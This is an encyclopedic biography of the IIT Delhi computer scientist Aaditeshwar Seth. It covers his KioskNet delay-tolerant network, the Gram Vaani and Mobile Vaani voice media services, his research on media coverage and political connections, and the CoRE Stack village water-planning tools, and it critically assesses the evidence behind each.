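# Aaditeshwar Seth: computer scientist, IIT Delhi professor and co-founder of Gram Vaani

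## Education and doctoral research on low-cost networks

Aaditeshwar Seth is an Indian computer scientist who builds information systems for poor and rural communities. He is a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi and a co-founder of Gram Vaani, a social enterprise that runs community media in rural India. He is best known for phone services that let people who read little, or have no internet connection, record and hear local news. More recently he has worked on open data and tools that help villages plan their use of land and water, and he has written a book on what technologists owe society.

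Most of Seth's work belongs to information and communication technologies for development (ICTD, sometimes ICT4D), a field that studies how computing and communications can improve life in poor communities. Much of it also concerns participatory media, in which the audience supplies the content, as with blogs, community radio and recorded phone messages. Both interests date from his doctoral studies, though at the time he expected people to read text on a screen.

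Seth graduated from IIT Kanpur in 2002 and then took his doctorate at the University of Waterloo in Canada. He names S. Keshav and Robin Cohen as his supervisors on his IIT Delhi page. His thesis, *Design of a Recommender System for Participatory Media* (deposited September 2008), covers much more ground than a doctorate normally does, and Seth concedes in the preface that it is unconventional. He opens with a farmer in rural India who has to choose next year's crop rotation and ought to know about world commodity prices, seed companies' plans, politics in wheat-exporting countries and the state of his own soil. One half of the thesis deals with getting such information to the village cheaply, and the other with picking the few useful items out of the 1.6 million blog posts that people were then writing every day.

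### A network carried by bus

The first half grew out of work on rural kiosks, where villagers share a PC to get birth certificates and land records, pay bills or send email. In the mid-2000s, the options for connecting these kiosks were poor. Dial-up lines were slow and could take three or four days to repair, satellite terminals were expensive, and long-range WiFi needed towers at least 18 metres high. In *Low-cost Communication for Rural Internet Kiosks Using Mechanical Backhaul*, presented at the MobiCom conference on mobile networking in September 2006, Seth, Kroeker and colleagues proposed using buses and cars to carry the data. They credited the idea to DakNet, an earlier system that had put wireless computers on vehicles, and added the naming, addressing, routing and security needed for a working network.

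The result is a delay-tolerant network, which stores data and forwards it when a link appears. An ordinary internet connection would not work here because the two ends are never online at the same time.

To send an email, a villager writes it on a recycled PC that starts up from a "kiosk controller", a single-board computer that draws about 7 watts and can run off a solar-charged battery. The controller wraps the email in a bundle with its own delivery instructions and saves it to disk so that it survives a power cut. When a bus carrying a similar computer arrives, the two machines connect over WiFi and exchange any data they hold for each other. The bus then drives to a city and passes a gateway, a computer with WiFi and a permanent broadband line. The gateway uploads the bundles to a proxy, which is a server on the internet. One half of the proxy keeps a session open with the kiosk for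 hours or days. The other half connects to an ordinary mail server in the usual way, so the mail server doesn't have to be modified to handle the delay.

Sending replies back to the right village is harder because the proxy has to choose the gateway and bus that lead there. In the prototype, each new user's registration message travels from the kiosk to the gateway, and every machine along the way records where the message came from. Replies then retrace that route. The method is simple, but if one machine on the route fails, replies have no other path until a new registration sets one up.

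The team aimed to build kiosks for less than $250 each in capital costs and, at a kiosk with about 500 users, to charge each user no more than 15 cents a month for email. Seth and colleagues wrote that contact between a bus and a kiosk or gateway lasts 20 seconds to 5 minutes, during which 100 KB to 50 MB could move in each direction.

The gateway's broadband connection can be the bottleneck. If a bus unloads 50 MB at a gateway whose line carries 100 kilobits per second, the speed the team took as typical, the upload takes about 67 minutes, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. The bus hands over the same data in five minutes at most. The team worked through a larger case, in which a bus visits ten kiosks, picks up 20 MB at each, and leaves 160 MB to upload, which takes nearly four hours. In such cases, a second bus at the same gateway would add to the delay, and a faster bus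 would not reduce it.

The 2006 paper describes an architecture but reports no performance measurements, which were left to future work. Its figure of 20 MB per kiosk comes from DakNet.

In the thesis, Seth also delays data on mobile phones to save money. Cellular data could then cost up to $25 per megabyte, and by his figures, sending a megabit over GPRS, a slow cellular data service, used about 7,500 millijoules of energy, compared with 21 over WiFi. His software, the Opportunistic Communication Management Protocol, can hold an email with photos for, say, three hours in case the phone's owner walks past a free hotspot. The kiosks ran the same software, which treated the bus as another kind of network.

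### What the pilot taught

Seth tested the design in a village before the MobiCom paper appeared. The system was called KioskNet by 2007, when Guo, Falaki and colleagues reported in *Very Low-Cost Internet Access Using KioskNet* that he had installed the prototype in Anandapuram, about 20 km from the city of Visakhapatnam in southern India, in the week of 16 May 2006. Installation took two days. The district's rural development agency had already set up more than 40 kiosks in the area. A government van that regularly made the trip for a microfinance scheme served as the bus, and the temperature inside it came close to 50 °C.

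The pilot was meant to test whether antennas, power supplies and circuit boards would work in such conditions, and the team admitted that the software was not well tested. It is decent evidence that one person can quickly put such a network together with solar panels and a car battery, but a prototype that runs for its builders is hardly evidence about use. Accounts of the pilot do not report how many people sent anything, what they sent, or whether they would have paid.

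It did change the builders' minds about the design. Guo and colleagues list three reversals in the 2007 paper:

- The first version used identity-based encryption, in which a person's name or phone number doubles as the key for writing to them. This suits a disconnected village, since the sender never has to look up a key. But one company controlled the technology and restricted its licences, so the team went back to conventional certificates.
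- To keep track of where users were, the first version relied on an experimental distributed database, which turned out to be slow and unstable. The team replaced it with the domain name system that the whole internet already uses.
- The team had assumed that only vehicles could reach a kiosk. In fact mobile networks were arriving, so the new version used every available link and sent control messages by SMS, for instance to warn a kiosk that a bus was coming.

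They judged the original "academically sound, but far too complex in practice". The third reversal is a problem for the whole idea, because much of the case for the bus depended on the team's view in 2006 that cellular companies were unlikely to offer fast data in poor rural areas any time soon.

The estimated cost of an average kiosk also rose, reaching about $450 in 2007: $250 for the single-board computer, $100 for batteries and $100 for the recycled PC. The computer alone used up the original budget. Running costs were about $65 a month, and Guo and colleagues argued that an operator could break even if a tenth of a population of 2,500 paid $3 a year. That would bring in $750 a year against costs of $780, so the claim roughly holds, but it leaves nothing for the operator.

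The team released a sturdier version of the software in July 2007, and rural clinics in Ghana used it to consult doctors elsewhere. In India, Guo, Derakhshani and colleagues (2010) write in *Design and implementation of the KioskNet system*, it was hard to persuade drivers to mount the boxes under their glove compartments and keep to certain routes. The Anandapuram pilot had not had this problem because it used a government vehicle that was already making the trip. The team replaced the vehicles with USB keys, which people who wanted the data could carry themselves. By May 2010 seven Indian community radio stations were using that version to share programmes and receive software updates, but most of the system's routing features went unused.

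### Choosing what to send

In the other half of the thesis, Seth considers which messages are worth delivering. He distinguishes between messages that give a reader context, by explaining an event in terms of the reader's own circumstances, and those that give completeness, by adding aspects and opinions the reader has not met. The same message can do either, depending on the reader. One of his examples is a pair of reader comments under a BBC story on the 2007 state of emergency in Pakistan, where a recent graduate's comment gives context to his classmates but mostly adds another point of view for everyone else.

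Seth estimates a message's context and completeness from who knows whom, without analysing the text. He draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued in 1973 that society consists of clusters of close friends (strong ties) connected by looser acquaintances (weak ties). Close friends tend to share a situation, so they should find one another's messages easy to understand, while acquaintances bring news from elsewhere. The measure of context therefore multiplies how tightly knit the reader's cluster is by how close the writer is to its other members, then adjusts for the message's length and the writer's credibility. The measure of completeness depends on how much of the neighbouring clusters the message's contributors cover together.

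The software puts these numbers into a Bayesian user model, a network of variables linked by probabilities, which it fits separately to each reader. Some readers, for example, want a wide range of opinions only if somebody also explains them, while others want no more after three articles. The model's inputs are the context and completeness that a new message would add, how much of each the reader has already had on the same event, and the freshness of the message. The software uses the reader's past ratings to estimate how these inputs combine, then predicts whether the next message will be useful.

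Seth and Zhang, in *A Social Network Based Approach to Personalized Recommendation of Participatory Media Content* (2008), tested their recommendation model on Orkut, a social network of the time. They asked volunteers to rate ten messages in each of four discussions, and got ratings from five people. The model performed almost as well as the usual alternative, collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar past ratings liked. It could also handle one volunteer whose tastes matched nobody else's, for whom collaborative filtering had no similar ratings to use.

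In his thesis abstract, Seth claims that his algorithms recommend with "an order of magnitude better performance" than the state of the art. That claim is based on the second algorithm, which predicts whether a reader will find a message credible. It weighs the reader's own experience, the opinion of the reader's cluster and the opinion of the general public. It also refines collaborative filtering by giving each pair of readers four similarity scores instead of one, according to whether a message supplies context or completeness to each of them.

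The data came from Digg, a website where users voted for news stories. Seth had more than 200 stories, all on technology, but only 85 of them had enough votes from the same people, and he ended up with 27 users. He trained the model on 67 stories, tested it on 17, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares yes-or-no predictions with what people actually did:

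MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the correct yes and no predictions, and FP and FN are the wrong ones. A perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

| Method | Mean MCC |
|---|---|
| Seth's enhanced collaborative filtering | 0.278 |
| Beta-reputation, made for online marketplaces | 0.064 |
| Basic collaborative filtering | 0.017 |
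| PageRank, made for ranking web pages | 0.007 |
| EigenTrust, made for file-sharing networks | −0.015 |

Seth reports a "sixteen-fold improvement", which comes from dividing 0.278 by 0.017. This is a poor way to state the result because the baseline is practically zero and its standard deviation is five times as large, so dividing by it can give almost any ratio. The gain would be forty-fold against PageRank and about four-fold against beta-reputation, while the ratio against EigenTrust is meaningless. It is fairer to say that the rival methods did about as well as chance on this data and that Seth's did noticeably better, though still far from well, since it worked for some users but was close to random for others.

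It is also unclear what the test measured, because Seth's dataset held only votes in favour and he had to count a missing vote as a judgement that the story was not credible. He argues that anyone who voted for at least 20 of the 85 stories was interested in the whole topic, but such a user may still not have seen the others.

Replaying old votes is a reasonable, low-effort way to compare algorithms, but it cannot show what a reader would do with a recommendation, since nobody in the Digg data ever received one. It is even less able to show whether better-chosen messages would help the farmer in the opening pages, whom Seth assumed to be literate and to own a mobile device with cheap internet access. Seth did not build the full system, and he had no suitable data to test the hybrid algorithm meant to combine usefulness and credibility. He returned to the problem at IIT Delhi with two students.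 In *Fairness and Diversity in the Recommendation and Ranking of Participatory Media Content* (Muskaan, Dhaliwal and Seth, 2019), they set out to give different viewpoints on a topic fair exposure, this time on a platform where people spoke their messages.

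## Gram Vaani and its field studies of voice media

Seth turned from text to speech because he saw that many villagers at the rural kiosks could not read well enough to use a PC. They had to rely on a skilled operator, who gained power over them. Seth wanted a medium that people could use without a go-between. He told the IIT magazine TechAmbit that audio is "the lowest common denominator that just about anybody can access".

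### From radio stations to the telephone

In late 2006 the Indian government began to let non-profit organisations run community radio stations, which broadcast over 10 to 15 km and make their programmes with local people. In late 2007 Seth wrote a proposal for the Knight News Challenge, an American contest for new ways of sharing local news. Seth (2019) recalls in *The Elusive Model of Technology, Media, Social Development, and Financial Sustainability* that he proposed to build open-source software for the stations and to sell advertising across all of them to cover their running costs. The proposal won $200,000 in 2008.

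Gram Vaani, whose name means "voice of the village", started in IIT Delhi's incubator in 2009. The company may have been registered a little earlier, since its registration number in *Gram Vaani*, a listing on the Indian charity platform Give, contains the year 2008. Accounts of who founded it differ. An interview from about 2014, which the company reposted in 2021 as *On Building World's First Voice-Based Social Network For Empowering Rural Communities*, credits Seth and Mayank Shivam. The company's website lists Seth and Vijay Sai Pratap, who trained in engineering, management and business law.

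Seth was chief executive at the time of that interview. A 2020 competition entry to MIT Solve lists him as co-founder and director, and Pratap was chief executive by about 2023. According to an undated ImpactSpace profile, *Aaditeshwar Seth*, he took temporary leave from IIT to build the company. The profile gives no dates for the leave and also describes him as teaching there, while IIT Delhi presents him as a faculty member who also runs Gram Vaani. He may have taken leave at some point, but one undated profile is weak evidence for it.

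The radio software, GRINS (Gramin Radio Inter Networking System), came out in 2009. Station staff could use a single console to schedule and archive programmes, put callers on air, exchange text messages with listeners and run polls. Some stations broadcast village council meetings by putting a phone in the middle of the room. Seth told TechAmbit that his automation equipment cost under $1,000, when such systems had cost more than $10,000. In *Building a Successful Technology Venture for the Bottom of the Pyramid*, Seth (2010) put the cost of a basic station, including the transmitter, computers and studio, at just under $10,000, and wrote that most NGOs spent over $25,000 on the studio.

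Independent reviewers counted 14 stations using GRINS in mid-2011, 11 run by NGOs and three by universities, according to Knight Foundation's *An Interim Review of the Knight News Challenge* (2011). One station estimated that it had 50,000 listeners and about 50 calls on an average day. The reviewers credited the project with prompting a police commissioner to act on complaints of brutality and corruption against migrant workers. They classed the project as holding steady at its original scope, not among the 17 of 31 early winners that had grown or been copied by other groups.

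The software worked, but there were too few stations to sell it to. The government had talked of more than 4,000 stations. In November 2010 India had about 20 run by NGOs and a handful run by educational institutions, and getting a licence could take almost a year. By about 2014 the country had 125 stations, and 32 of them, about a quarter, used GRINS.

This ruled out the advertising plan, because companies would not pay to advertise on a few stations in the north and a few in the south. Direct sales also did badly, because NGOs buy equipment with project grants, and a station that was already running had to pay for GRINS from its operating budget. It was easier to sell the software through a transmitter manufacturer, as part of the package for a new station, but that again depended on new licences.

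Gram Vaani therefore moved to interactive voice response (IVR), an automated phone system that callers use by pressing keys and recording their voice. IVR needs no broadcasting licence and works wherever there is a phone signal. The team had tried something similar in 2010 in an East Delhi slum, where residents could call a toll-free number to complain about problems such as blocked drains or toilets without taps. The team planned to play the recordings through a loudspeaker in the streets.

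The new product, vAutomate, was a set of IVR tools for other organisations. It included discussion boards, surveys, helplines and a complaint-tracking system. It sold well, but Seth considers many of the projects failures. Some organisations had no clear use for the tools, and others could not move their staff's manual work onto a phone system. Several had not expected good recordings to take so much effort or callers to need teaching.

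Gram Vaani did better with one of its own pilots in 2012, when it worked with rights activists in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The activists encouraged people to record their problems with wages, schools, clinics and electricity. They took these recordings to officials, who often acted faster once the public could hear the complaints. The service, first called Goonj, was taking over 2,000 calls a day by the time of a 2013 interview with MediaNama, an Indian news site. Gram Vaani decided to run it as a media business of its own and renamed it Mobile Vaani.

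### How a complaint travels

A labourer in Jharkhand who has not received his wages from the national rural employment programme can dial the Mobile Vaani number for his district. The server rejects the call and rings him back, so he pays nothing. He can then use the keypad to browse other people's messages before recording his own.

A moderator at Gram Vaani listens to the recording before anyone else can hear it. Moderators reject poor audio, abuse, unverified claims and messages that seem politically motivated. If they reject the recording, the system phones the labourer with recorded advice on making a better one. If they publish it, anyone who calls the district's number can hear it. A local volunteer then takes the complaint to the responsible official, and the moderators help with reminders. Officials also use the service to announce schemes or publicly promise to fix a problem.

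Gram Vaani gives the example of a young widow from one of India's Scheduled Tribes whose husband had gone to Delhi for work and died there. Nobody had reported the death. She told her story on Mobile Vaani, someone in Delhi contacted her with the details, and the company passed the published recording to the director of Jharkhand's labour department. The state then paid her the compensation its rules provided for. This is the company's own account, but it is persuasive as a single case because the state is unlikely to have paid for a death it did not know about.

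At its peak, Mobile Vaani handled more than 10,000 calls a day from 100,000 different users a month, according to *An Analysis of Impact Pathways arising from a Mobile-based Community Media Platform* (Moitra, Kumar and Seth, 2021). That is about three calls per user per month. Users left 400 to 500 recordings a day, so if both figures describe the same period, callers left a recording in roughly one call in twenty and only listened in the rest.

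### Paying people to spread the word

The engineers had assumed that people who owned phones would know what to do, but most had never used an IVR system. Many were unfamiliar with the idea of a news service they could speak on. In-person training worked best, and the company looked for a cheap way to provide it.

Mobile Vaani at first offered users money for each person they trained. According to Seth's *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019), some users got phone numbers from mobile shops and spam databases and claimed to have trained the numbers' owners, so Mobile Vaani ended up spamming strangers.

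The company then recruited volunteers from among the early users who had learned the technology quickly, and covered their expenses for travelling to villages to demonstrate it. But a small field team could not coordinate dozens of volunteers across a state, and many volunteers left when they found that the stipend was not a wage.

Gram Vaani split each state's service into district chapters, each with its own phone number and a club of volunteers. Each club meets every month and elects a coordinator, who deals with the field team. The company pays each club according to its number of active users, and the members divide the money equally. Volunteers can also earn individual payments for good recordings and for organising local events. Seth reports that attrition fell to "practically zero" and that the company repeated the model in thirty chapters.

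These payments probably worked better partly because the company could check what it was paying for. People who keep calling are harder to fake than a list of phone numbers. Club members also share the money, so they have a reason to notice if someone isn't doing any work.

The clubs chose their own priorities. One club with many farmers among its callers got agricultural institutes to answer the farmers' questions, while another arranged careers advice for young people. Almost all reported local news. Giving volunteers this much influence was risky. Some early volunteers came from human rights groups and discouraged callers from recording folk songs and poems because they thought the service was for politics. In one club, a class conflict broke out after members elected a lower-class volunteer as coordinator. Gram Vaani learned of such cases because users complained on Mobile Vaani or in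 field meetings.

### The evidence that it worked

The broadest evidence is a survey of several hundred users, which Seth summarises without giving the exact number or explaining how the company chose them.

| What users reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt more connected to their cultural roots | 88% |
| Became more politically aware | 85% |
| Had strong offline support from volunteers in solving problems | 84% |
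| Valued the dialogue as a way to understand other viewpoints | 69% |
| Saw it as different from mass media because anybody can speak | 67% |
| Gained agency in taking up local government problems themselves | 64% |
| Learned new ways to express their views | 50% |

The figure for volunteer support is the easiest to trust, because users know whether somebody helped them. The other figures rely on users' own judgments of how the service changed them. People who tried the service and gave up were presumably not surveyed, and political awareness may also have risen among users' neighbours who never called. The survey had no comparison group and no measurements from before people joined, so it cannot separate the effect of Mobile Vaani from that of cheaper phones, an election or getting older.

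Seth also refers to nearly a hundred in-depth interviews. These are evidently the 98 stories that Moitra and colleagues gathered from 2013 onwards using a method called Most Significant Change. Participants describe what has changed for them since they joined, then discuss the stories in groups and agree on which outcomes they value most. The researchers sorted the material under 125 codes and grouped the effects into individual learning and collective agency.

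The stories clearly show why people trusted the service. A 53-year-old man near Dhanbad said television hardly covered Jharkhand and newspapers covered only the towns. Others valued hearing their words go out unedited, and a few said local newspaper stringers had wanted bribes to carry their news. During a strike by contract teachers, listeners could hear the teachers, their pupils and the parents in turn.

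The stories cannot show how common any of these effects were. The storytellers were users and volunteers who came to monthly meetings, so they were probably keener than most callers. They were asked to describe changes, so people who had noticed none were unlikely to be included. One of the three authors had co-founded the company, though the team brought in a researcher to give an outsider's view.

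A third body of evidence is the more than 300 impact stories that users recorded on Mobile Vaani, many of them about officials who fixed a problem. These are stronger evidence than reports of feeling empowered because they describe events, such as a payment or a repair, that an outsider could in principle check. But they cover only successes, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of complaints that were never resolved. Similarly, the company received more than 7,000 grievances during the COVID-19 lockdown, according to its entry to MIT Solve, but this count does not show how many it resolved.

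Gram Vaani has also run campaigns on maternal and child nutrition. Seth credits them with changing attitudes and behaviour, and reports that awareness indicators improved by 15 to 25% on the company's platforms. He gives no sample size or baseline with that figure, so it is hard to interpret.

A phone survey that the company ran with the White Ribbon Alliance, a maternal health charity, gave a more specific result. The survey covered 18 variables on the quality of care that pregnant women received. Seth said in the Gram Vaani interview that 20% of the data was more than 75% accurate, and that software could identify this part automatically. He thought this part was enough for a detailed analysis of health facilities. It might be, but only if the women who gave usable answers had received much the same care as the rest. They may not have, because women who find phone menus easy may well be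 better educated.

Because Mobile Vaani grew district by district, researchers could have tested its effects better by surveying the next few districts before chapters opened there and comparing them with districts that were still waiting. There is good reason to believe that the service helped some poor people get what the state owed them, but little basis for estimating how many it helped or how much the average caller gained.

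### Who was left out

Most volunteers were men, who found it hard to approach women in villages where custom kept the sexes apart. Women were also less likely than men to be literate or own a phone. Gram Vaani tried an all-women club. Seth described its members as extremely dynamic, but they could not travel freely, and their active audience stayed small. A later project reached many more women through self-help groups, which meet regularly to manage their savings, though groups of very poor women met irregularly because their members were busy working.

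Gram Vaani knew it could grow quickly by offering more local news, but Seth admits that this worked reliably only with young men who lived near towns and were already fairly well off. That makes the 98 stories harder to interpret, because most of the storytellers were poor and came from lower castes or tribal communities. Mobile Vaani was meant for such people, but they may not have resembled the listeners who accounted for much of its growth.

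### The unsolved finances

Poorer users also cost more to reach and interested advertisers less. Gram Vaani raised about $600,000 in equity between 2013 and 2015, including $500,000 in 2013 from the Media Development Investment Fund and 23 members of the Indian Angel Network, who were making their first social investment. Gram Vaani planned to expand until its audience was large enough to attract advertisers.

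By 2019 Gram Vaani had found no follow-on investment. Seth describes a catch-22, because Mobile Vaani was too small to attract much advertising, and without advertising it could not raise the money to grow. He had concluded that impact investors, who look for social benefit as well as profit, avoid risk and prefer familiar kinds of business, such as private schools or clinics. An investor might describe this caution less harshly, since nobody had shown that advertising could pay for a media service for the rural poor, and Seth himself calls the idea questionable.

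Philanthropic grants kept the company in business. Donors wanted to reach the poorest, which suited Gram Vaani, but they mostly paid for programmes on health, gender or financial literacy. These took up most of the staff's time. Mobile Vaani shrank somewhat, and its work on local government, one of the main reasons for starting the company, got little attention.

The state did not step in either. Seth describes two pilots that he considers successful and that the government declined to expand:

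- In the first, an automated call told workers on the rural employment programme when the government had paid out their wages, and let them register a grievance if the money was wrong. The central government formed a committee, but took up none of the recommendations.
- In the second, social workers could adopt stalled complaints about welfare benefits and help people to complete the missing paperwork. Officials cooperated with the pilot but did not make it standard practice.

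Seth suspects that officials will pay for uncontroversial work, such as health messages, but avoid anything that threatens the status quo. The government did fund some of Gram Vaani's health programmes, which is consistent with his view. He also concedes that the company may have presented itself badly, since the state regularly buys space in ordinary news media. Two refusals are too few to show the reason, and a new procedure can also fail to spread for more ordinary reasons, such as cost or a change of personnel.

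Gram Vaani raised new equity in about 2023. Acumen, a fund that invests in businesses serving the poor, led the round, and the Media Development Investment Fund put in more money. The investors did not disclose the amount, but Acumen's India director said it would last two years, according to ImpactAlpha's *Deal spotlight*. By then Gram Vaani also earned money from market research and could survey 850 users in three weeks. Acumen hoped that companies would start to see these communities as customers. Seth had worried four years earlier that a business built around customers would neglect people with nothing to spend.

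The company has kept looking for new uses for its recordings. *SUKHSANDESH* (Singh, Garg and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that Seth co-wrote, describes an AI service that would answer spoken questions about sexual health. The service would draw on a Gram Vaani collection that includes 3,708 transcribed questions from callers. If someone had asked a similar question before, the software would retrieve the existing answer. Otherwise, a language model would write one. An animated figure would speak the answer. The paper does not report a trial of the service.

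Gram Vaani's leadership has been stable since the Acumen round. Kannaiah (2025) introduced Seth as a co-founder of both Gram Vaani and the CoRE Stack, his newer project on village land and water. Give still listed Pratap as Gram Vaani's chief executive in August 2026.

The current size of the audience is much less certain. In January 2026 Gram Vaani's website listed a staff of over 100 and more than 3 million "lives touched" in over 20 states. It also claimed 100,000 monthly users and 10,000 calls a day "now", but Moitra and colleagues had given the same figures in 2021 for a peak that had already passed. Acumen's *Gram Vaani Bridges the Information Gap in Media-Dark Areas of India* counts the 3 million as unique callers since the service began, so the total includes people who called once years ago. Acumen's India director told ImpactAlpha that 4 million young people had signed up to a single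 channel, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 3 million.

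## Professorship at IIT Delhi and research with public and satellite data

Seth joined the computer science department at IIT Delhi in 2009, the year Gram Vaani started. *A Computer-based Approach to Analyze Some Aspects of the Political Economy* (Sen, 2021), a doctoral thesis he supervised, lists him as an associate professor. He was a full professor by June 2025, when the journalist Kannaiah interviewed him. In February 2026, he signed himself Microsoft Chair Professor in the email thread *CoRE stack is among the finalists in the AI for ALL challenge*.

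Seth runs the Appropriate Computing Technologies for Development (ACT4D) group at IIT Delhi. In a statement for prospective students, ACT4D (2023) distinguishes between consumers, who can pay for technology, and citizens, who have rights whether they can pay or not. The group builds tools for citizens. It expects students to find research problems by meeting people, and then to work with organisations active in villages to get the resulting tools into use.

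For years that organisation was usually Gram Vaani. The company gave the lab real problems and users, and in return received research it could not have paid for. Seth lists doctoral students who worked on community radio stations, on how citizens deal with officials over welfare schemes, and on Mobile Vaani itself. The drawback is that the co-founder's own students produced much of the research on Gram Vaani.

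Seth at first believed strongly that letting people create and share information could "set many things right in the world". He came to think that successful programmes often fail to grow because they lack capital or support from policymakers. The government, for example, declined to expand two Gram Vaani pilots. He also came to think that corruption, low wages and misallocated public money can undo what successful programmes achieve. The lab therefore began to study how policies get made and who benefits. One early project searched crop prices for signs of illegal hoarding.

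### Who gets heard on policy

In 2019 Seth and his students released the Giant Economy Monitor, a website on biases in Indian policymaking for journalists, activists, policymakers and citizens. Sen's thesis describes the research behind the website, which covers links between companies and the government, news reporting on policies, and debate in Parliament.

In *An Attempt at Using Mass Media Data to Analyze the Political Economy* (2019), Sen, Chhillar and colleagues, including Seth, examined how seven national English-language newspapers had covered four technology policies since 2011. The policies were Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's biometric data; Digital India, a campaign that includes fast internet for rural areas; cashless payments; and e-governance, which moves government services online.

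They started with a few keywords for each policy, added frequent terms from the articles these turned up, and repeated the search until the list stopped growing. They ended up with 4,853 articles on e-governance, over 12,000 each on Aadhaar and Digital India, and 18,315 on cashless payments. Software then picked out people and organisations, merged different spellings of the same name, separated statements by a person from statements about them, and scored how positive the wording was. The measure of attention was simple:

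relative coverage = statements in which a person appears / total for all people and organisations

The team added up the shares for each group, counting statements both by and about its members:

| Group | Aadhaar | Digital India |
|---|---|---|
| BJP, the ruling party | 24.81% | 78.61% |
| Congress, the main opposition | 25.18% | 5.91% |
| Bureaucrats | 2.51% | 2.59% |
| Business people | 0.66% | 2.69% |
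| Celebrities | 1.40% | 1.87% |
| Academics | 7.09% | 0.06% |

Sen and colleagues conclude that politicians dominate the debate and that academics get negligible coverage on all four policies. The Digital India figures fit this, but on Aadhaar academics got more than ten times the coverage of business people. In the original table, the columns for the other two policies are almost identical, which looks like a copying error, so the table's figures need some caution. In a separate count of opinion pieces, academics got about 8% of the coverage on Aadhaar and 0.6% on Digital India, while the BJP got 57% and 85%.

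The team also grouped the articles by topic. Enrolment centres got the most space in the Aadhaar coverage and smart cities in the Digital India coverage, while problems with subsidised food rations, which matter most to the poor, got much less. When four of the authors checked samples by hand, they found that the software had correctly classified the sentiment of 75 to 79% of statements and the topic of 74 to 78% of articles. Errors at that rate could account for small differences in coverage, but probably not large ones.

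The paper's broader claim is harder to accept. It found that politicians and business people both spoke warmly of the policies, took this as a sign of shared ideology, and argued that it strengthened the case for investigating links between the two groups. But a minister launching a payments policy and an executive selling a payments app would both sound positive even if they had never met. Newspapers also have good reason to quote ministers, who decide what happens next. And since the seven newspapers studied are in English and have largely middle-class readers, the results may not hold for the Hindi or regional press.

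A companion study, *Studying the discourse on economic policies in India using mass media* (Sen, Ghatak and colleagues, 2019), added social media and questions asked in Parliament. Sen reports in his thesis that social media mostly followed the newspapers' choice of topics, and that neither the press nor Parliament covered the concerns of all sections of society fairly.

### Links between companies and government

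The Monitor's research also covered "interlocks", the personal ties between company boards and the state. In 2018 the group reported that these ties had increased over the previous decade. Sen compared the trend with randomised networks, which helps to rule out chance as the cause, but not better record-keeping. If more registers and news go online each year, researchers will find more links even if the true number stays the same.

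Seth and four co-authors later used the same method to study whether such links benefit companies, in *How Do Political Connections of Firms Matter during an Economic Crisis?* (Chen, Chiplunkar and colleagues, 2023). They started with lists of about 20,000 politicians, 11,000 senior bureaucrats and 65,000 company directors, and searched more than five million news articles for family ties, friendships and meetings between them. If an article reports that a director is a politician's son-in-law, the software marks the companies on whose boards he has served as connected. By this definition, 867 of the 31,492 firms in the study (2.75%) had connections before 2016.

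The crisis was demonetisation. In November 2016 the Indian government cancelled 86% of the country's currency overnight, and both cash and credit ran short. Connected firms were already older and larger than the rest, so a plain comparison would have been misleading. The authors gave more weight to unconnected firms whose earlier growth resembled that of the connected ones, and then estimated:

Y_it = α_i + α_dt + α_jt + β(Connected_i × Post_t) + γX_it + ε_it

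Y is an outcome such as the logarithm of sales for firm i in year t. The three α terms account for permanent differences between firms and anything that affected a whole district (d) or industry (j) in a given year. X is other controls, such as tax paid, and ε is the error. Post equals 1 from 2016 to 2019, so β measures how much connected firms' outcomes after the shock exceeded what would be expected from their earlier record and the comparison group.

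In the published version, Chen, Chiplunkar and colleagues (2025) estimated that the gain in income and sales was 8 to 10% and lasted more than three years. Connected firms paid suppliers and creditors later, borrowed more from the government, and replaced expensive long-term bank loans with short-term credit that needed no collateral.

Well-run companies may still both attract politicians and cope better with a crisis. The researchers' best reply is that recent connections mattered more than old ones, which would be odd if firm quality explained everything. They also point out that the advantage was no larger where the cash shortage was worse, but this is less convincing because a friend in government should help more where credit is scarcer. In an earlier summary, *The role of political connections of firms during a crisis*, Chen, Sekhri and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that they could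 not tell whether firms used their connections through requests, reputation, threats or promises of later favours. The study is good evidence that connected firms had an advantage, but it does not establish that any official acted improperly.

### From satellite image to check dam

Most of Seth's research has since moved to land and water, through the CoRE Stack (Commoning for Resilience and Equality). Its builders describe it as digital public infrastructure, or shared digital systems that others can build services on. According to CoRE Stack's *Our Team*, a non-profit called the CommonsTech Foundation for Participatory Technologies hosts and manages it, and IIT Delhi, IIT Palakkad and others contribute research.

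Suppose a village is short of water and wants a check dam, a low wall across a stream that slows rainwater so more of it soaks into the ground. Machine-learning models first use satellite images to map land use at different times of the year, and a partner organisation, WELL Labs, helps collect observations on the ground for comparison. Hydrology models add estimates of rainfall and how water moves through the area. Software then turns these CoRE Stack datasets into indicators for a sub-district or a micro-watershed, the small area that drains into one stream.

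Villagers can view the results on a phone. They enter the village's location and the platform suggests what to build and where. They check the suggestions against what they know of the place and submit a request online. The panchayat, the elected village council, must approve the plan before the government's rural jobs scheme can pay people to build the dam.

The villagers' check matters because an error in the land-use map carries through to the suggested site, and because residents may know things that satellite images don't show, such as who controls access to the stream. Seth told Kannaiah that decisions under the jobs scheme were often top-down in practice, and that local power relations affected where structures went. If the dam ends up beside a big landowner's field, a small farmer can point to the public map, but the map doesn't give the farmer a vote on the panchayat, where the same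 landowner may have influence.

Villagers could also come to depend on the staff of the partner organisations, because maps and dashboards take some skill to read. This would repeat the problem of the kiosk operators.

### Growth without measured results

The project began in the summer of 2022, when teams from Gram Vaani and IIT Delhi made field visits to learn about villages' needs, mainly those related to water. Development began in earnest in 2023. Field tests of the first tools ran from late 2023 into early 2024, and several pilots followed in 2024. Development sped up when some of Gram Vaani's engineers moved to the CommonsTech Foundation to work on the CoRE Stack full-time.

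By early 2026 partner organisations were using the CoRE Stack to prepare plans in over 800 villages, according to IIT Delhi's *Congratulations to CoRE Stack*. The project also reached the top 20 of more than 1,350 entries to the AI for ALL Challenge, part of India's Global AI Summit, but not the top ten. Seth told colleagues afterwards that competition was stiff, with a need to show scale and direct action, and that "we cannot fall into a comfort zone". Several rivals sold data to insurers and lenders, whereas the CoRE Stack had not yet demonstrated a business model. One possibility he had raised with Kannaiah was that villages could earn carbon credits for restoring their water tables.

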